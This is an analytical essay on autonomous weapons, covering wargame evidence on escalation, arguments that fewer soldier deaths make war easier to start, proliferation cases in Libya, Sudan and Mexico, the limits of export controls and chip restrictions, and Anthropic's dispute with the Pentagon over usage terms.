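False alarms during the Cold War show why the extra time matters. US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious ones between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Officers had to assess each one before they could dismiss it. A weapon that attacks automatically when it detects a threat leaves them no time to do so.

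Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, explored the problem in a wargame that they described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It set China against the United States and its allies in a future in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda recounted the main moves for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2020:

1. The United States and Japan held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses on fully automatic. China only watched.
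2. On the advice of an AI system, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The US side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew, causing the first deaths.
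6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The US side said that it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account puts more weight on two other causes. The Americans could not interpret a machine-made plan, and China treated uncrewed targets as safe to attack. The fully automatic missile defenses, the clearest example of machine speed in the account, did not trigger any escalation. RAND also did not report a matching game without autonomous systems, so there is no way to know whether the same players would have fought anyway.

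Wargames can show that a chain of events is plausible and how people reason about it, but not how likely it is. Players know that nobody will die, and the designers decide what goes wrong. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played a US-China crisis in which an AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The misfire was part of the scenario, so the game could test how the experts would respond to such an accident but not how often one would happen. Small changes in a game's design may also affect the results. A September 2026 War on the Rocks article on wargames with AI players suggested that the models' escalation might be explained more by the game's objectives than by the models themselves, though a few runs could not settle the question.

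### Whether fewer deaths make war easier to start

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could make war more likely even without an arms race or a malfunction. Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will object. If machines do the fighting, fewer soldiers are at risk, so a strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home. Two equally strong states might be more willing to begin small clashes, which could grow into larger ones.

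Better weapons would make this worse, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers, leaving a government fewer deaths to justify. Greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem, which would exist even if autonomous weapons harmed no more civilians than ordinary armies do. The number of wars matters as well as the deaths in each. If the weapons halved the deaths in an average war but made wars three times as frequent, total deaths would rise by half.

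The paper predicts that the weaker side will adapt. If it cannot kill the invader's soldiers, it may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians to hurt the invader in some other way. Fewer soldiers and reporters would also be on the battlefield to see what the machines did. The paper therefore recommends that states keep significant numbers of people on the battlefield alongside autonomous weapons. This policy is hard to defend to soldiers' families, because it deliberately keeps some soldiers in danger to make their government more careful.

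They did not test the argument themselves, but research on drones supports part of it. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies in which US presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. He also notes that some scholars think the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties. The effect is probably weaker where voters have little influence. Russia, for example, has continued its war in Ukraine despite very heavy losses.

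Lin-Greenberg's own experiments concern what happens after a state has sent its drones. In 2017 he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a US response to the loss of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over a fictional ally. Four teams were told that the enemy had shot down a Predator drone, and three that it had shot down a similar aircraft and killed its crew of four. None of the drone teams proposed military strikes ("We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said), but all three of the other teams did.

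Seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and Lin-Greenberg drew no statistical conclusion from them. Still, the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have proposed strikes regardless of the aircraft, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. A survey of 158 US military officers also found milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Real events fit the pattern too. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later.

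RAND's analysis offers a way to reconcile these results with its game, in which uncrewed systems helped a conflict grow. According to Fukuda, RAND considered escalation least likely when people decide and machines are at risk, and most likely when machines decide and people are at risk. Lin-Greenberg tested the safer combination. In another wargame, he found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect little retaliation. China made that calculation in the RAND game, and the allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine.

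Lin-Greenberg's findings are compatible with the claim that fewer deaths make war easier to start. In a talk on his book, summarized in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that drones can make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. But a state that keeps losing drones may eventually hit back harder. Lin-Greenberg (2019) also acknowledged in *Game of Drones* that wargames cannot predict how a real crisis will unfold.

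The drones in these experiments were also remotely piloted and unarmed, and the teams that lost one were reacting only to the loss of a machine. But if an autonomous weapon attacks by mistake and kills a crew, the government that lost the crew is in the position of the three teams that chose to strike, and it may be unable to tell whether anyone ordered the attack.

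## Who gets the weapons, how they are abused, and what export controls can do

The IEEE committee worried about customers ranging from governments of every type to militias, criminals and private companies. Most evidence about how such customers get weapons comes from armed drones with human pilots, which have spread further than autonomous weapons. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) counted at least 20 countries with armed drones, and noted that some non-state groups already used crude models like those hobbyists fly.

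### Buyers and routes of supply

Both democratic and authoritarian governments can buy these weapons from manufacturers. Azerbaijan, an authoritarian state, used Israel's Harop loitering munition in 2016 (Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*). When a democracy uses such weapons, other governments tend to judge it by the cause it is fighting for. Many have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of lethal autonomous weapons because they sympathize with its fight against Russia (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*).

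Militias and rebels usually depend on a foreign government to send weapons and often the people to operate them. Weapons also change hands after the first sale. In April 2020 a photograph from Libya appeared to show a Polish Warmate loitering munition, and defense publications guessed it had come from Turkey, which had bought some in 2018. Armies also capture weapons from each other. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) thought one side had possibly taken an armored carrier from the other. It also held Wagner, a Russian private military company, responsible for bringing armored vehicles into the country, so companies can supply weapons as well as buy them. Criminal groups don't need any of these sources, because they can build a weapon from a commercial drone and some explosive.

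Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models of loitering munition that at least 16 states had acquired by April 2023. The catalogue is a selection, so the number of owners is probably higher. All 24 models could apparently navigate by themselves to some degree, which does not make them autonomous weapons, and most manufacturers advertised that a person approves each target. At least eight models had some form of target recognition, according to their makers or other sources. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2, but concluded that the munitions appeared to have a latent ability to select and strike targets without further human action. If so, a state that buys a supervised weapon may already own one that can operate autonomously, and it is then too late for the exporter to refuse the sale.

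Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite this research for a stronger claim, that at least 14 models besides the Kargu-2 may be able to follow and attack individual people autonomously. Bode and Watts list 14 models, including the Kargu-2, but as munitions that can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. Carrying such a warhead doesn't show whether a person or the munition picks the target.

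### Libya in 2020

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya's civil war. Turkey supported the UN-recognized Government of National Accord against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, whose suppliers included the United Arab Emirates and Russia. A UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that the government's side had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said they used drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. The panel added that these autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

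It left the main points unproven. It described how the weapons had been programmed, but did not say that any Kargu-2 had attacked on its own or killed anyone, and the word "or" leaves unclear which attacks piloted drones carried out. It mentioned "significant casualties", but only in reference to Haftar's Pantsir air-defense systems. An article from The Verge, included in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the ICRC, says that Haftar's forces in general suffered the casualties.

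STM's denials settle little, because the company advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the panel's report came out. Afterward it said that an operator controls every strike, and its chief executive said that the drone could not attack unless someone pushed a button. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only its description of the weapon. Outside experts also disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that nobody could be sure, and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting. Kallenborn also said that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is attacking autonomously or under manual control. This would be a serious problem for a treaty, because investigators at the scene might be unable to tell a violation from a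 permitted attack.

The Kargu-2's autonomy is therefore only alleged, but its transfer is better established. The UN panel held Turkey responsible for sending it in breach of the embargo. The panel also listed an Israeli-made Harpy among the arms for the same side, without naming a supplier. Many experts do regard the Harpy as an autonomous weapon. The recipient was a recognized government, unlike the warlord in the IEEE's example. The embargo already made the delivery illegal under international law, and Haftar's suppliers ignored it too.

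### Sudan and Mexico

In Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, both sides have drones from abroad. Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved in the conflict. The army has received Iranian and Turkish drones. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces fly Chinese-made drones, which by many accounts come through the United Arab Emirates, though the Emirates deny arming the group. After a drone strike in North Darfur in March 2025, Amnesty International identified fragments of a Chinese guided bomb and concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly re-exported it. A UN arms embargo covers Darfur but not the rest of Sudan.

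Drones have done severe harm to civilians. In December 2025 they hit a kindergarten and a hospital in the town of Kalogi and killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. These attacks are not evidence of autonomy, because crews fly the larger drones remotely and some of the long-range ones can head for coordinates entered before launch.

Mexico's cartels don't need a patron. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, showing that cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. There were 260 in the first half of 2023, a pace that would more than double the previous year's total. This record, too, contains no autonomous attacks. Kempkey and colleagues write that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has spread so far. Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that cartel members joined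 Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks were already rising well before those reports appeared.

The spread of piloted drones is good evidence of how autonomous weapons would be supplied, since a patron that ignores an embargo on one weapon will probably ignore it for another. It is weaker evidence of how fast they will spread. Autonomy makes a weapon easier to use, because a cartel would no longer need trained pilots and one person could launch many drones at once, but harder to build, because someone has to train software to recognize targets and get it to work on a moving aircraft. Militias may therefore get autonomous weapons later than they got piloted ones, and do more damage with them once a patron supplies them. If free software makes the weapons easy to build as well, the Mexican figures could understate what is coming.

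### How export controls work

Governments try to prevent such transfers through licensing. When a manufacturer applies for a license, officials check the product against a control list and consider the buyer and the likely use. They approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a promise not to resell. Three international agreements guide these decisions, but each government decides for itself.

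| Agreement | What it covers | What members undertake | Where autonomous weapons escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Category I: missiles and drones able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Category II: various less capable systems and parts | A strong presumption of refusing Category I sales; case-by-case review of Category II | Most small, short-range weapons fall below the thresholds |
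| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Lists of weapons and dual-use goods, including some civilian drones that can fly for 30 minutes or more | To control listed items under national law and share information | Software already in the public domain is exempt; China is not a member |
| Arms Trade Treaty (in force since 2014) | Eight categories of conventional arms, including combat aircraft and missiles | To refuse transfers that they know would serve atrocities, and to assess the risk of others | Software is not mentioned; the United States and Russia are not parties |

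The Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds were set out of concern about missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. A Kargu-2 weighs 7 kilograms and flies 10 kilometers, which puts it far below them. Wassenaar's munitions list does cover small military drones, but Turkey belongs to both arrangements and sent the Kargu-2 to Libya anyway. Such controls depend on the exporting government wanting to prevent the transfer.

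Software is harder to control than hardware, even for a government that wants to control it. A trained target-recognition model is a file that fits on a memory card, so it is harder for customs officers to stop than a crate. Military targeting software usually needs an export license, but an engineer can build it from general object-recognition programs that are free to download. A civilian drone could therefore leave a country legally and be made into an autonomous weapon after it arrives.

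The United States has loosened its export rules for larger drones. In 2020 it decided to treat those that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour as Category II, whatever their payload, which freed them from the presumption of refusal. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review sales of advanced drones as it does sales of crewed fighter aircraft, rather than missiles. Supporters of looser rules argue that strict ones send customers to China, as happened with the United Arab Emirates. Unable to buy armed American drones, it bought Chinese Wing Loong IIs, and the UN panel held it responsible for moving at least nine of them from a base in Libya to one in Egypt, in breach of the embargo. A sale under American conditions might have been better, but only if Washington had been willing to enforce those conditions against an ally.

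China has tightened its export rules. Since September 2023 it has required licenses to export certain drone engines, cameras and radio equipment, and a year later it banned the export of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. Yet Russia still gets most of the critical electronics in its drones from China, either because officials enforce the rules selectively or because buyers conceal what the parts are for.

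### The Lancet's computer

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile because people with the necessary skills work all over the world, much of the software is free, and an autonomous weapon needs only a small chip. Their example is the V-Bat, a US-made drone that can fly in swarms. Its maker lists a computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while the US export limit they cite for AI chips was 4,800 trillion. They also expected Chinese companies to make an equivalent of the V-Bat's chip soon.

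Russia's Lancet tracks its targets with a Jetson TX2, a credit-card-sized module that Nvidia released in 2017 for robots and other machines. A rule that limits only the most powerful chips would not cover this module. But since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States has required a license to send almost any computer chip to Russia, however weak, and normally refuses to grant one. A Russian buyer can get around this by using a trading company in a third country, which claims the modules are for factory robots when it orders them and then sends them on to Russia.

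For Russia, then, the weak point is enforcement more than the list of controlled goods. The Lancet is evidence that some chips get through, but Russia may still have built fewer Lancets than it would have with free access to the market, because smuggled parts cost more and arrive less reliably. Calling the controls "futile" is therefore accurate if they are meant to keep autonomy away from a determined state, but too strong if they are meant to slow that state down.

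Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that restrictions can backfire, as when the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen early in the Cold War and he went on to lead China's rocket program. They would leave research open and instead protect trained weapon models and military datasets. They expect the scarcity of good military data to limit the weapons' effectiveness more than chips will.

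Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, agree about the chips but still want controls. They note that Ukraine uses recognition models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on cheap Nvidia modules. They also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to find radars and missile components on US and allied destroyers. They argue that the United States focused on computing power because it is easy to measure and never defined the weaponization it wanted to prevent, which made its chip rules easy to bargain away. The government issued a broad framework in January 2025, announced within four months that it would rescind the framework, and in December let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

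Gupta and Reddie propose basing export controls on what a system can do or what someone intends to do with it. Independent testers would measure whether a combination of data, software and chips can perform a dangerous task, such as recognizing targets in poor images, and officials would adjust export thresholds to match. This could work for tasks that require rare hardware. But for the Lancet, testers would find that a chip from 2017 is enough, and the government would have to license the computers in ordinary robots or give up on controlling the hardware. The proposal is more promising for finished targeting software and datasets, where it resembles what Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend. Controls on datasets would still have limits, because anyone near a harbor can collect images of warships.

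### Customer checks and locks

The IEEE committee's know-your-customer duty would have made little difference in these cases. In Libya, the exporting government knew whom it was arming. Cartels can buy drones in shops, and the company that first sold the Lancet's module may have checked a customer that looked respectable.

A stricter version would track the product after the sale. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose this for the chips that train the largest AI models. They want a global registry, checks on buyers and on the chips' location after sale, built-in limits that owners cannot remove, and "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a valid license code to keep working. They acknowledge that some of these measures are not ready, and that the hardware changes are the furthest from ready. A registry would also be much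 harder to keep for the small modules in drones and robots than for expensive chips in large data centers.

The IEEE's authorization codes do not restrain a lawful buyer who receives the keys, but expiring licenses could. If the exporting government had to renew the keys every few months, it could cut off a buyer that attacked civilians. Anyone who had captured the weapons or bought them secondhand would also lose the use of them when the keys expired, unless they replaced the lock. But few armies would accept a weapon that a foreign government could disable during a war, and the governments most likely to abuse it would have the most reason to buy elsewhere.

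### When a supplier refuses

A supplier can also try to limit what a lawful buyer does with its product. The AI company Anthropic tried this under a $200 million contract it signed with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26, a day before his deadline. In March he declared its AI model, Claude, a supply chain risk, and the department told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

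Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but did not claim that such weapons would always be wrong. The Pentagon held that a private contractor should not restrict what the military may lawfully do. The Pentagon's position has merit because voters can hold a government responsible for how it fights but cannot vote out a company, and commanders need to know that their tools will work when they want them. But allowing "any lawful use" sets only a loose limit while no treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails.

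Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations. She found that the government had acted to retaliate against a critic, not on evidence that Anthropic could sabotage its model, as Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

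The dispute was about what Claude might do in future, and neither side said Claude was already running an autonomous weapon. Loitering munitions like the Lancet also use far smaller models, so Anthropic's refusal would not keep autonomy out of them. The case matters more for the IEEE's remedies, which depend on makers' willingness to turn customers away. Even in a democracy with independent courts, Anthropic lost much of its military business by refusing, and its rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that same week. In her August ruling, Lin accepted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as MeriTalk reports, but not to punish the one it had rejected. If higher courts keep that distinction, American suppliers will lose only the sale if they refuse such uses, while suppliers in countries without independent courts could lose far more.
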